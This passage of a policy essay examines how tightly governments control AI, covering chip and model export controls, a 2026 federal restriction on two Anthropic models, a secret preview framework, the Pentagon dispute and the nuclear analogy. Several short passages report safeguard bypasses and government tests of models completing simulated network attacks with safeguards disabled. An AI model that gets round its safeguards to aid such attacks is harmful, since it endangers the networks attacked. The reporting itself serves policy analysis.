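### How large is the difference?

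The Pentagon once funded much of the world's research. The table uses figures from *The Global Research and Development Landscape* (Sargent and Gallo, 2021), a study for Congress. Multiplying the first three rows gives the fourth.

| Share of research and development spending | 1960 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| United States, as a share of the world | 69% | 30% |
| Federal government, as a share of the United States | 65% | 21% |
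| Defence, as a share of the federal government | 81% | 49% |
| US defence, as a share of the world | 36% | 3.1% |

After inflation, the American government's spending on research has more than doubled since 1960, while that of American business has grown to more than fifteen times its 1960 level. The American share of the world total had fallen to about 31 per cent by 2020 because other countries also spent more, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Global Research and Development Expenditures*. Part of the fall in the third row comes from a change in what officials count as research. The figures cover every field, so they do not measure AI directly, but they show that an important new technology is now much more likely to come from a company than it was in 1960.

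The Manhattan Project cost $2 billion, or roughly $27 billion in 2017 prices. In 2017 Amazon and Alphabet, Google's parent company, together spent $30 billion on research and development of all kinds. In February 2026 Amazon told investors to expect about $200 billion of capital spending, which covers buildings and equipment, that year. Alphabet expected $175 billion to $185 billion, and much of both companies' spending was for AI. Amazon alone planned to spend more than five times the cost of the Manhattan Project, which is about $37 billion in 2026 prices.

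This comparison overstates the relative scale of the companies' spending, because the American economy was much smaller in the 1940s. The Manhattan Project cost about 0.9 per cent of what the country produced in 1945. Amazon's planned spending for 2026 is about 0.6 per cent of American output, and the two companies' combined plans are about 1.2 per cent. Even as a share of output, the two companies planned to spend more in one year than the Army spent on the entire bomb project.

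### Does private origin make control harder?

Ownership is the most obvious difference. The Atomic Energy Commission inherited plants that the state had already built, whereas companies own the data centres, chips and weights of most leading AI models. Private ownership changes how a government would control AI more than how difficult control would be. A government that took a data centre would have to compensate the owner, but it could easily locate the building. It could also leave the owner in place and regulate what happens inside, as the United States has done with private nuclear reactors since the 1950s.

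The experts are a more serious obstacle. Leung observes that the American state never developed the capacity for AI research to match that of firms and universities. Officials therefore depend on the industry's own staff to explain what a rule would do. Those staff can also refuse to cooperate. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and the company decided not to renew the contract. Even if a state seized a firm's computers, it could not easily force researchers to have good ideas. Privately employed researchers may still accept state control, however. Most of the Manhattan Project's leading scientists came from universities, and they accepted military secrecy because they feared a German bomb.

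The state is also a minor customer for AI. In 1965 two government programmes used nearly all the chips made. In mid-2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Even if paid in full within a year, that sum would be about 1.5 per cent of OpenAI's 2025 revenue of about $13 billion, and less than 0.1 per cent of Alphabet's 2024 revenue of $350 billion. Other agencies buy AI too, so the government's total share is higher, but a company could do without a customer of this size. Officials have largely lost the ability to steer the industry through their purchases, though they can still pass laws, which apply to a company whether or not it sells to the state.

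Public dependence on AI makes some controls much harder to impose than others. Nobody lost a useful service when the Army closed off fission research in 1942. By October 2025, OpenAI counted 800 million people using ChatGPT every week, and many businesses had built AI into their products. Withdrawing such a service would anger far more people than the export rules on encryption did, which cryptographers and banks fought. But nobody yet depends on a model still in training, so a private industry with many users pushes governments to control new models and leave existing ones largely alone. Users may even demand some kinds of regulation, as aircraft makers did in the 1920s.

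AI's foreign connections make secrecy harder to impose but also give governments other means of control. AI research was already international when companies took it over, and it became more so. American institutions supplied 41 per cent of the authors at major AI conferences in 2012 and 34 per cent in 2017, while the Chinese share rose from 10 to 24 per cent. A country that imposes secrecy on such a field may drive away foreign staff and investors, and the work can continue elsewhere. The Manhattan Project also relied on foreigners, including Fermi and Szilard, but in wartime they had few other places to go. However, a government can control foreign sales and shareholdings without restricting its own citizens. It can require export licences or limit foreign ownership, as the United States did with radio companies.

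### Requisition, license or buy

Someone who expects tight control can reply that a determined state can still requisition, license or buy private property. The US Navy took over private radio stations in 1917, and the Pentagon bought up a private satellite's pictures of Afghanistan in 2001. Since 1950, the Defense Production Act has let the president require companies to fill government orders before other orders.

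Private ownership does not guarantee that an industry will escape government control. But a government that did not create an industry usually needs new legal authority to control it, and the courts may check that it has that authority. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. Although steel was plainly important to the war, the Supreme Court made him return the mills less than two months later because Congress had not authorized the seizure.

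A government that takes over an industry also has to preserve what made the industry valuable. Radio stations kept working under naval officers because the equipment changed little from month to month. If an AI laboratory's best researchers left after a takeover, its model might soon be outdated. Licensing avoids this problem because the researchers keep their jobs and their employer, and it costs the state much less than buying the company. A government that wanted early control of a private AI industry would therefore probably find licensing easiest and outright ownership hardest.

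### Private firms in China

China's leading AI developers are also mostly companies. Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent built their businesses on search, shopping and messaging, and DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund. In July 2017 the state set out an industrial plan to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, and it later named several companies as national champions.

The Chinese government has more ways than the American one to influence a company it does not own. Many large firms have Communist Party committees. In 2021 a state-backed investor bought 1 per cent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and received a seat on its board. A 2017 law requires organizations and citizens to assist the intelligence services. Regulators can also act with little warning. In November 2020 they halted the financial company Ant Group's public share sale two days before trading was due to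 begin. No court was likely to overrule them in the way that the Supreme Court had overruled Truman.

Private ownership is therefore a weaker barrier to control in China, where the state also has more influence over experts. According to press reports in 2025, some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports. But the state does not necessarily use its power to control a technology. In January 2025 DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model for anyone to download. The following month President Xi Jinping invited its founder and other business leaders to a meeting in Beijing.

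## How tightly is AI governed so far?

By December 2026 the American government had restricted exports of the best AI chips for four years, and access to two finished AI models for eighteen days. Americans were otherwise free under federal law to develop, own and publish AI models. Some critics argue that, in practice, companies need the government's approval before they release their most powerful models. Whether AI counts as tightly governed at first depends partly on whether these critics are right, but even more on when the ten years began.

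### Ownership and classification

The American government does not own any of the leading AI developers. It came closest in August 2025, when it took a stake of about 10 per cent in Intel, but Intel makes chips rather than frontier models, and the government got no seat on its board.

Classification has not gone much further. The government keeps its own military AI work secret, and the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 still lets it suppress a patent application, but no law makes AI research secret from the moment it exists, as the Atomic Energy Act does with bomb designs. Such a law would probably conflict with the First Amendment. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, call the classification of AI research a "classic prior restraint", a ban on speech before anyone has spoken, which American courts rarely allow. They think the amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not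 its weights. Both work for organisations concerned about dangerous AI and were looking for lawful ways to restrain it, so they had no reason to exaggerate the obstacles. If they are right, the officials whom Andreessen met in 2024 had picked the harder target, because a court would be more likely to let the government restrict a model's weights than a branch of mathematics.

### Export controls on chips

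Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialized chips, most of them designed by the American company Nvidia. In October 2022 the Commerce Department began requiring a licence to send the fastest of these chips to China. The rule also covered the machines that make advanced chips, and it required Americans to get a licence before helping Chinese factories produce such chips.

The first version of the controls applied only to chips that were fast both at calculating and at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia therefore made chips for China that calculated just as fast but had slower links. A year later the department stopped considering link speed, and Nvidia designed the H20, which had much less calculating power. Since then the controls have changed direction several times, much as those on satellites did.

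| Date | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| August–October 2022 | Letters to chipmakers, then a public rule, require licences to sell the fastest AI chips to China | Tighter |
| October 2023 | A new rule covers the versions that Nvidia had made for China | Tighter |
| January 2025 | The "AI diffusion" rule extends chip licensing to most of the world and adds model weights | Tighter |
| April 2025 | Nvidia needs a licence to sell even the H20 to China | Tighter |
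| May 2025 | The Commerce Department announces that it will rescind the diffusion rule | Looser |
| July–August 2025 | The government allows H20 sales again, and Nvidia agrees to hand over 15 per cent of the revenue | Looser |
| December 2025 | President Trump agrees to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a much more powerful chip, for a 25 per cent share | Looser |

These rules are tight governance by the definition used here, since they are binding and limit who may export a technology. They are also much better evidence than the Cold War embargo, which covered typewriters as well as computers, because officials wrote them with AI in mind. But they restrict only chips, which are one input to AI, and apply only to foreign sales. An American start-up can still buy as many chips as it can afford and use them to train any model it wants.

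The loosening of chip controls in 2025 is hard to explain if they exist only to protect national security. A government that believed H200 chips would strengthen China's army would be unlikely to allow their sale in return for a quarter of the price. Supporters argued that the sales would keep Chinese firms dependent on American technology. American satellite makers and software companies made the same argument in the 1990s.

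### Export controls on models

The American government has tried three times to control exports of AI software itself. In January 2020 it required licences, but only for certain programs that use neural networks to analyse satellite images.

The second attempt was far broader. The diffusion rule of January 2025 would have required a licence to send the weights of the most powerful models to much of the world. It covered models that had taken more than 10²⁶ calculations to train and whose developers had not published the weights. Companies had until 15 May to comply, but on 13 May the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* quotes the department's reason, which was that the rule "would have stifled American innovation". The department also stopped officials from enforcing the rule,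 so the limit on weights never restricted anyone.

The third attempt did take effect. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreigner access to two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The requirement covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), another American company had told officials that researchers could bypass the models' safeguards and use them to find and exploit unknown software flaws. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. Export limits on encryption had also ended up affecting Americans.

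The company and the government disagreed about the danger. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic wrote that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow method, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws. Anthropic was defending its own product, but the government did not publish its evidence. Lawyers at Mayer Brown thought the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials some factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence.

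The lawyers had more doubts about the legal grounds. The department had never before treated an AI model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as something it could control. It also treated using a model over the internet as an export, although it had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to extend the department's powers to remote access, which suggests that those powers did not already cover it. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada soon sued.

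On 26 June a second letter exempted Anthropic's foreign staff and certain "trusted partners" from the restriction on Mythos 5. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, according to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026). The government withdrew while its legal authority was still in doubt, as it had in the *Bernstein* case over encryption.

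This was the tightest federal control that any American AI developer had faced. The government decided who could use a commercial product and which of the company's engineers could work on it. But eighteen days of such control do not make AI a tightly governed technology. The NSA's secrecy orders of 1978 lasted for months, and cryptography still did not become tightly governed in the United States.

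### From a reporting duty to a voluntary preview

No federal law requires a licence to develop or release an AI model. President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 used the Defense Production Act to require companies training models above a certain size to tell the government about their plans, their protection of the weights and the results of their safety tests. The companies did not need permission to continue. President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

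Trump issued his own order on 2 June 2026, after Anthropic announced in April that its model Mythos was unusually good at hacking. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), sets up a three-step preview.

1. Federal agencies develop a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models".
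2. A developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days.
3. The developer and the government together choose "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, who get the model before other customers.

The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, and the public release comes after that, so a company that follows every step may keep the public waiting for more than a month.

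The order describes the scheme as voluntary, and a separate clause says that nothing "in this section" authorizes a mandatory licence for developing or releasing AI models. That clause does not stop agencies from using their existing powers under other laws, which another clause expressly preserves. The Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic, which arrived ten days later, relied on export law, so it went against the order's voluntary approach without contradicting its wording.

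The administration finished the detailed framework around 1 August but did not publish it. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), staff showed it to selected companies at the White House on 4 August. During the government's review, a company would have to limit its employees' access to the model, store it in a high-security environment and log everyone who used it. The framework covers only closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, and explicitly exempts open models after release. It does not clearly define a "state-of-the-art" model or a national security risk.

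This is nearly the reverse of the plan Andreessen described, in which officials would have shut out start-ups and open-source developers. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says officials seem to fear a "closed AI oligopoly" more than Chinese competitors. Excluding open models leaves a large gap, since many of the best ones are Chinese. According to Axios, officials have considered other ways to restrict the Chinese models, including a blacklist and rules on which companies may host them.

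### Is the voluntary framework really a licence?

Adam Conner, who leads technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that AI is tightly governed. He set out his reasons in August in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the center, and returned to the subject in Lawfare on 13 October. He writes that no single measure creates a licensing system, but that together the measures have the same effect as one.

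Conner's argument relies on what happened after the letter to Anthropic. On 26 June, two weeks later, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 but released it only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. The company said the government had asked it to limit the release this way. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and wrote that OpenAI had planned to give everyone access. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch. Conner thinks a company that has seen officials take a competitor's product off the market cannot treat their next request as optional.

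Secrecy makes the problem worse, because a company cannot appeal to rules it has never seen. Conner imagines a president giving one political party early access to a powerful model before an election, or holding back one company's model while letting a competitor's go ahead. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) still could not establish in October which models the framework covered, who had seen it, or whether companies could share their models with foreign governments.

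Writers with different politics have reached a similar conclusion. When Trump signed the order, a blogger at the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, predicted that it would become an involuntary system of approvals. In the foundation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), the same writer took the restrictions on Fable and GPT-5.6 as confirmation. More than 25 groups from left and right asked the White House to publish the framework in September. Stan's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026) says officials had generally left smaller and open-source developers out of the August preview, so the large companies knew rules that their smaller competitors did not. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) adds that the NSA both sets the standard and judges which models meet it, with no outside expert to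 catch mistakes.

But the case for calling this a licence has weaknesses. By its own account, Anthropic had worked with the government for weeks before the launch to test Fable's safeguards, so it was not punished for refusing a preview. The episode shows that the government could withdraw a model, but not that it would do so because a company had declined to take part. Companies may even have learned from it that cooperation offers little protection. OpenAI's broad launch was also approved within twelve days, and anyone who publishes a model's weights is outside the system.

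The courts might also refuse to enforce a compulsory version. An article in Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully require permits without a statute, and that judges would quickly block an attempt. This is a good argument against a formal licensing rule, but a company that depends on the government's goodwill may comply with an informal request rather than sue.

The framework is not tight governance as defined here, because no law forbids developers from releasing a model without a preview. But it is more coercive than the NSA's voluntary review of cryptography papers, because OpenAI had just seen the government force a competitor's models offline, whereas the cryptography researchers had seen it retreat from its secrecy orders. A clearer test would come if a company refused a preview and released a powerful closed model anyway. If the government did nothing, Conner's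 argument would be much weaker.

Conner thinks that another administration might also have acted against Mythos, and he wants Congress to consider giving the president a temporary power to restrict dangerous models, with public disclosure and court review. Anthropic likewise said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent legal process. If Congress followed this advice, a licensing power set in law would replace the informal one, and AI would better fit the claim that strategic technologies are tightly governed at first.

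### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The government's dispute with Anthropic began over how the armed forces could use the company's models. Anthropic had relaxed its terms for national security work, but its contracts still prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, told his department to require "any lawful use" in its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave the company three days to agree, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), whose account follows the appeals court's opinion. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

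Hegseth had made two threats that were difficult to reconcile. He threatened to use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply the department on its terms, which would have implied that the country could not do without the company. He also threatened to declare the company a risk to the department's supply chain, which implied that its products were too dangerous to use. He carried out the second threat on 3 March, when he determined that Claude presented "a significant supply chain risk". Three days later the department ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

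The department relied on two laws, so the company had to fight in two courts.

- Under a law on military procurement, Hegseth issued a designation that Anthropic challenged in San Francisco. A federal judge suspended it on 26 March. In August the court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and had denied it a fair hearing. The judge noted that officials had kept negotiating with the company after calling it a threat, and were discussing the use of Mythos in sensitive work.
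- Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, he issued a parallel designation that Anthropic challenged in the federal appeals court in Washington. That court refused to suspend it in April and upheld it by two votes to one on 25 September. The majority found "ample support" for the department's view that Claude was a security risk.

Because the rulings concern different laws, the department can obey both and still keep Claude out of its systems. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse expects the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s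 Case Next?*, 2026).

The designation is an unusually harsh use of the state's power as a customer, because it affects the department's contractors as well as its own staff. It is not tight governance, because Anthropic can still develop Claude, publish it and sell it to everyone else. The result would have been different if Hegseth had used the Defense Production Act, since a company that must supply the state on the state's terms has lost part of its control over its own technology, even if it keeps every other customer. Nobody knows whether the courts would let the government use the act to rewrite a company's terms of use or make it retrain a model.

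Three days after his order on previews, Trump signed a memorandum telling the military and the intelligence agencies to adopt frontier models quickly. The memorandum also bars suppliers from disabling systems that soldiers depend on, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster*. This is another condition of purchase. Such conditions support the weak claim that a state will insist on authority over its own army's tools, but they do not limit who may build AI.

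### The European Union and China

The European Union has the most detailed binding rules on AI, but most of them do not count as tight governance either. Its AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine their developers in August 2026. A developer whose model took more than 10²⁵ calculations to train must normally notify the Commission, test for serious risks, protect the model from theft and report major incidents. Other parts of the act ban a few uses, such as certain kinds of social scoring, and set conditions for AI in fields like hiring and education.

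Nobody needs a licence to develop a model in Europe, and a company of any nationality can sell one there if it meets the safety requirements. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can order a developer to withdraw a dangerous model. That would be a severe restriction, but the power exists to address a product's risks, not to keep models from rival countries. The act also exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so Europe's strictest AI law covers the uses least related to strategic rivalry between states.

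China comes closer to licensing. Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before offering the public a chatbot or similar service capable of influencing opinion. Officials had registered 302 generative AI services by the end of 2024. The requirement is binding and works much as Britain's radio licences did, but its main purpose is to control what citizens read, and it does not cover research or services offered only abroad.

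China also restricts exports of some AI technologies. In August 2020, while the United States was pressing ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, Beijing added several AI techniques to its list of technologies that need an export licence. They included personalised recommendation algorithms, which TikTok depends on. In October 2026 the government drafted further export controls on AI.

The 2020 list counts as tight governance by the definition used here. But like the American chip rules, it restricts only exports, and it covers particular techniques rather than AI as a whole.

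### When did the ten years begin?

The table applies the early-control claim to the United States using three starting dates. Its last column excludes the narrow 2020 rule on satellite images and the eighteen days in June 2026.

| Starting date | Ten years end | If chip controls count | If only lasting limits on AI models count |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Dartmouth Conference, 1956 | 1966 | Does not fit | Does not fit |
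| The Toronto image-recognition network, 2012 | 2022 | Fits, by a few weeks | Does not fit |
| ChatGPT, November 2022 | 2032 | Fits; the controls came first | Undecided |

If the count starts in 2012, the result depends on which government action is used. The Toronto network entered its contest at the end of September 2012, and the Commerce Department published its chip rule on 7 October 2022, about a week after the ten-year limit. But the department had already written to Nvidia on 26 August to require licences for Nvidia's two best chips, about five weeks before the limit. A difference of a few weeks is too small to support a general conclusion about governments.

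The answer also depends on the country. If we count from 2012, China's 2020 export list came well within the deadline, but its registration system missed it by less than a year. Both met the deadline if we count from ChatGPT's release.

The earliest date best matches how historians date other technologies. They date aviation from the Wright brothers, not the jet engine, and computers from Colossus. But apart from Licklider and his colleagues at ARPA, few officials in those years expected much of AI. Early AI is therefore a weak counterexample to the claim, for the same reason the internet is.

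One could reasonably date AI from 2022 instead, because chatbots are very different from the early programs that were also called AI, and governments had little to fear from a program that proved theorems in logic. But the later date makes the claim much easier to satisfy, since chip controls were already in force when ChatGPT appeared and six years remain for any other controls. It also means that the more than half a century AI went without serious controls no longer counts as a failed prediction.

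### How well did Leung's predictions hold up?

In 2019 Leung applied her model of growing conflict between the state, firms and researchers to AI. She predicted more legal constraints on firms, more pressure on them to serve defence, less influence for researchers and more export controls.

Leung's prediction about export controls was right. The United States restricted chips in 2022 and briefly restricted models in 2026, while China restricted some AI techniques in 2020 and has since drafted further controls. The prediction was somewhat easier to make because Congress had passed a new export law in 2018 and the Commerce Department soon named AI as a candidate for control. Controls have also been less steady than her model suggests, because the American government dropped its rule on model weights and allowed exports of better chips to China just as AI was becoming more powerful.

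She was also right about pressure to serve defence, and Anthropic's case is a more extreme example than most people would have imagined in 2019. But other firms needed less persuading. OpenAI removed its general ban on military uses in January 2024, and Google dropped its promise not to build AI for weapons in February 2025. The day after Anthropic refused Hegseth's terms, OpenAI agreed to supply AI for the Pentagon's classified systems. The government gained a good deal of cooperation simply because companies wanted the work or did not want to leave it to competitors.

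Legal constraints on firms have grown, but unevenly. The AI Act covers European developers, and since January 2026 California has required the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. The federal reporting requirement introduced in 2023 no longer applies, and Congress has not replaced it. The prediction has been right about Europe and perhaps half right about the United States, the country Leung studied.

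The influence of researchers is the hardest to judge. Those outside the companies now build a smaller share of the technology than they once did. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* found that companies produced nearly 90 per cent of the notable models of 2024. But academics have helped persuade politicians that AI is dangerous, and governments have set up institutes to test it. However, the White House invited companies to preview its framework in August 2026, and outside groups were still asking to read it a month later.

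## Where does the comparison with earlier technologies fail for AI?

People compare AI with nuclear weapons more often than with any other technology. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history or theory, and sorted them by the problem they address. Some cover the early years, when physicists and governments first worked out what to do about fission. Others cover rivalry between states, or international bodies such as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes. The newest group covers domestic safety rules, such as those for nuclear power stations.

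Critics say the two technologies are too different for the comparison to help. Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful without a close resemblance, and gives three ways it can be.

- It can supply concepts. Hendrycks and colleagues adapted the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction into "mutual assured AI malfunction", in which no country tries to dominate through AI because its rivals could sabotage its data centres.
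- It can supply warnings. Toby Ord concluded from Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project that AI developers should not put off safety work until the last moment, because secrecy will not keep their rivals far behind.
- It can make drastic proposals respectable. Statesmen once seriously discussed handing all dangerous atomic work to an international authority, so a similar plan for AI is harder to dismiss.

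This is a good defence of studying nuclear history, but it does not help with forecasting. A concept or a warning can still be useful when two technologies differ greatly. The inference that governments will control AI early because they controlled fission early holds only if AI shares whatever made them act and made control work. Hatz also left out works that discussed the comparison without engaging closely with a nuclear case or theory, so the 43 works included probably lean towards writers who already thought the comparison worth using.

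### Gibbons's case against the nuclear comparison

In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) argues that comparing AI to the Manhattan Project is misdirecting American policy. The comparison is already used in government. In 2024 a congressional commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire advanced AI, and in February 2025 the Energy Secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2".

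Gibbons thinks other writers have neglected three parts of the comparison: who decides to use the technology, how safety works in the two fields, and the Manhattan Project label itself. She sees a likeness in the first, since an American president can order a nuclear launch alone and the head of an AI company can decide to release a model that may eventually harm millions of people. But a missile kills within half an hour of the order, whereas a model does its harm later, through people who use it for malicious ends. Gibbons also quotes Ankit Panda and Christopher LaRoche, both specialists in nuclear policy, who wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that nuclear weapons offer "no comparable analog" to giving the public a powerful capability that anyone can use and improve.

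The difference is smaller for closed models. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers can withdraw a model, as Anthropic did in June 2026, but nobody can withdraw published weights. Gibbons's comparison is also awkward for anyone who wants the state to stay out. Some nuclear powers require more than one person to approve a launch, and members of Congress have proposed limits on the president's power to use nuclear weapons first. If AI companies needed a second approval from the government before a release, they would in effect need a licence. Gibbons herself wants to give the government space and time to deal with the dangers of advanced AI.

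Panda and LaRoche do not reject the comparison altogether either. In *Trust, but P(verify)*, written with James McKeon, Panda (2026) still applies it to verification, which means checking that others are honouring an agreement. In the past, the main obstacles to verification were political, even when the technology was also limited, and Panda expects the same for AI. In their podcast episode *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue that governing AI at home is more urgent than building international frameworks.

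### A model is easy to copy and hard to make

A trained model is a file that can be copied, whereas a state has to produce plutonium in a reactor. On 16 July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, and scheduled its weights for release later that month. At one byte per parameter, the weights take up 2.8 terabytes and fit on an external hard drive. Controls on encryption failed partly because software could be copied in the same way.

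Using the copy is more expensive. Just holding those weights in memory would take about 20 Nvidia H200 chips, which have 141 gigabytes each. Training a new frontier model takes thousands of chips, and *Sovereign by necessity?* reports that the cost of staying at the frontier grows by a factor of two to three and a half every year. The United States and China hold about 90 per cent of the computing power that developers use to build and run frontier models. The supply chain is even more concentrated, with one company in Taiwan, TSMC, making most of the best chips using machines from one company in the Netherlands, ASML.

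AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) accepts that this chain is concentrated but rejects the comparison between chips and uranium. Smugglers have reportedly moved large numbers of Nvidia chips into China, and Chinese firms may eventually learn to make their own. Expertise that is slightly behind the leading edge also spreads quickly.

Tests of Kimi K3 give some idea of how far published models lag behind closed ones. In July, British and American government institutes tested it on a simulated company network, where a complete attack took 32 steps. It reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models did so six or seven times. The institutes had switched off the closed models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so the results don't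 show what customers could get those models to do. The bottleneck seems to give those who control it a lead, but anyone with enough chips can run a model that sometimes breaks into a weakly defended network.

Easy copying can also lead to government involvement. Hastings-Woodhouse cites RAND's finding that preventing determined states from stealing model weights may be impossible without government help. A company that cannot protect its weights may ask for the kind of protection Los Alamos had, which would probably bring some of the same secrecy.

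### What Kaplan's figures mean for rules based on computing

Several governments have used the hardware bottleneck to decide which models a rule should cover. They count the operations, such as single additions and multiplications, used to train a model. President Biden's reporting order, the rescinded rule on exporting weights and California's law all set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations. A hundred thousand chips, each completing 400 trillion operations a second, would reach it in about 29 days. A developer can estimate the number before training starts, when nobody can yet test the model's abilities.

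On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published figures suggesting that this line is badly placed. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, he wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took under 10²⁶ operations to train. Public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high. He also wrote that better algorithms have been the main source of recent growth in what models can do.

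A rule that started at 10²⁶ operations would therefore have missed most of a year's releases from one of the leading developers. The European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ would cover more of them, but a lower threshold helps only for a while. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated that algorithms become about six times as efficient every year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take about 1.7 × 10²⁵ in a year and 2.8 × 10²⁴ in two, which is below even the European threshold. Officials had to keep raising the export limit on supercomputers, but they would have to keep lowering an AI threshold, and each cut would bring in smaller developers.

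Nuclear inspectors have an easier task than AI inspectors would. According to Panda, the IAEA's main job is to detect in time whether anyone has diverted a "significant quantity" of nuclear material, which is 8 kilograms for plutonium. Better weapon designs need somewhat less, but designers cannot cut the amount to a sixth every year. Chips are also harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive.

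Computing power still matters, and Kaplan calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Besides the final training run, researchers need chips to test ideas, including algorithms that make training cheaper, and companies need them to serve customers. Limiting how many advanced chips a country can buy therefore still slows its developers, but a rule based on the size of a single training run may miss important models.

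Anthropic has an interest in where regulators draw these lines, so Kaplan is not a neutral source. But outsiders' estimates were too high because only the developers know the true numbers, which is another weakness of such rules. To enforce them, officials must either trust the companies or put inspectors in the data centres.

### Can controls pick out the dangerous models?

Nuclear power supplies less than 10 per cent of the world's energy, and fission still matters in world politics mainly because of the bomb. AI has uses in nearly every trade, so AI Frontiers argues that governments should work through the bodies that already regulate fields such as medicines and aviation. Supporters of controls can reply that rules can cover only the most capable models and exempt tools such as spam filters. The American export order of June 2026 named only two models.

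This reply is correct but incomplete, because the most capable models are also the ones that customers most want. Power stations mostly burn uranium enriched to between 3 and 5 per cent, while a bomb typically uses about 90 per cent, so an inspector can tell them apart by testing a sample. Inspectors have no such measurement for a frontier model, because one that can find a flaw in a bank's software for the bank's own engineers can find the same flaw for a thief. Hickey, one of the writers whom Hatz reviews, draws a similar lesson from the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Before anyone can verify limits on AI, engineers will have to make permitted and forbidden systems easier to distinguish.

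A developer can partly separate good uses from bad ones by making a model refuse some requests or by checking who the customers are. A government could require these precautions, which would restrict what people do with a model more than who may build one. The rules for early aircraft and genetic experiments worked in much the same way.

### Is there an equivalent of the first bomb?

A country either has a nuclear weapon or does not, and even a crude one changes how other states treat that country. AI Frontiers argues that AI is more like engines or electricity, whose value depends on how well they perform. If so, governments have no obvious moment to act.

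Gradual progress can still produce a sudden change in what a technology is good for. In March 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported that the best public models could complete more than half of a simulated attack on a company. They managed nearly six times as many steps as the best models of eighteen months earlier, but none could finish. By July the strongest closed models were finishing the institutes' 32-step attack more often than not. An attacker who can't complete the last few steps gets nothing, so those steps matter far more than the earlier ones. This makes American officials' alarm at Mythos easier to understand.

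The first atomic bomb marked a single threshold, but AI may have several such thresholds, including one for hacking, another for designing pathogens and others that nobody has thought of. A model can cross them at different times. Officials also need to run tests to know that a model has crossed one, whereas the whole world learned about Hiroshima. AI Frontiers allows that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, might create a single threshold by giving its first owner a lasting advantage, but calls the concept "ambiguous and unproven".

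### Do governments need to agree on the danger?

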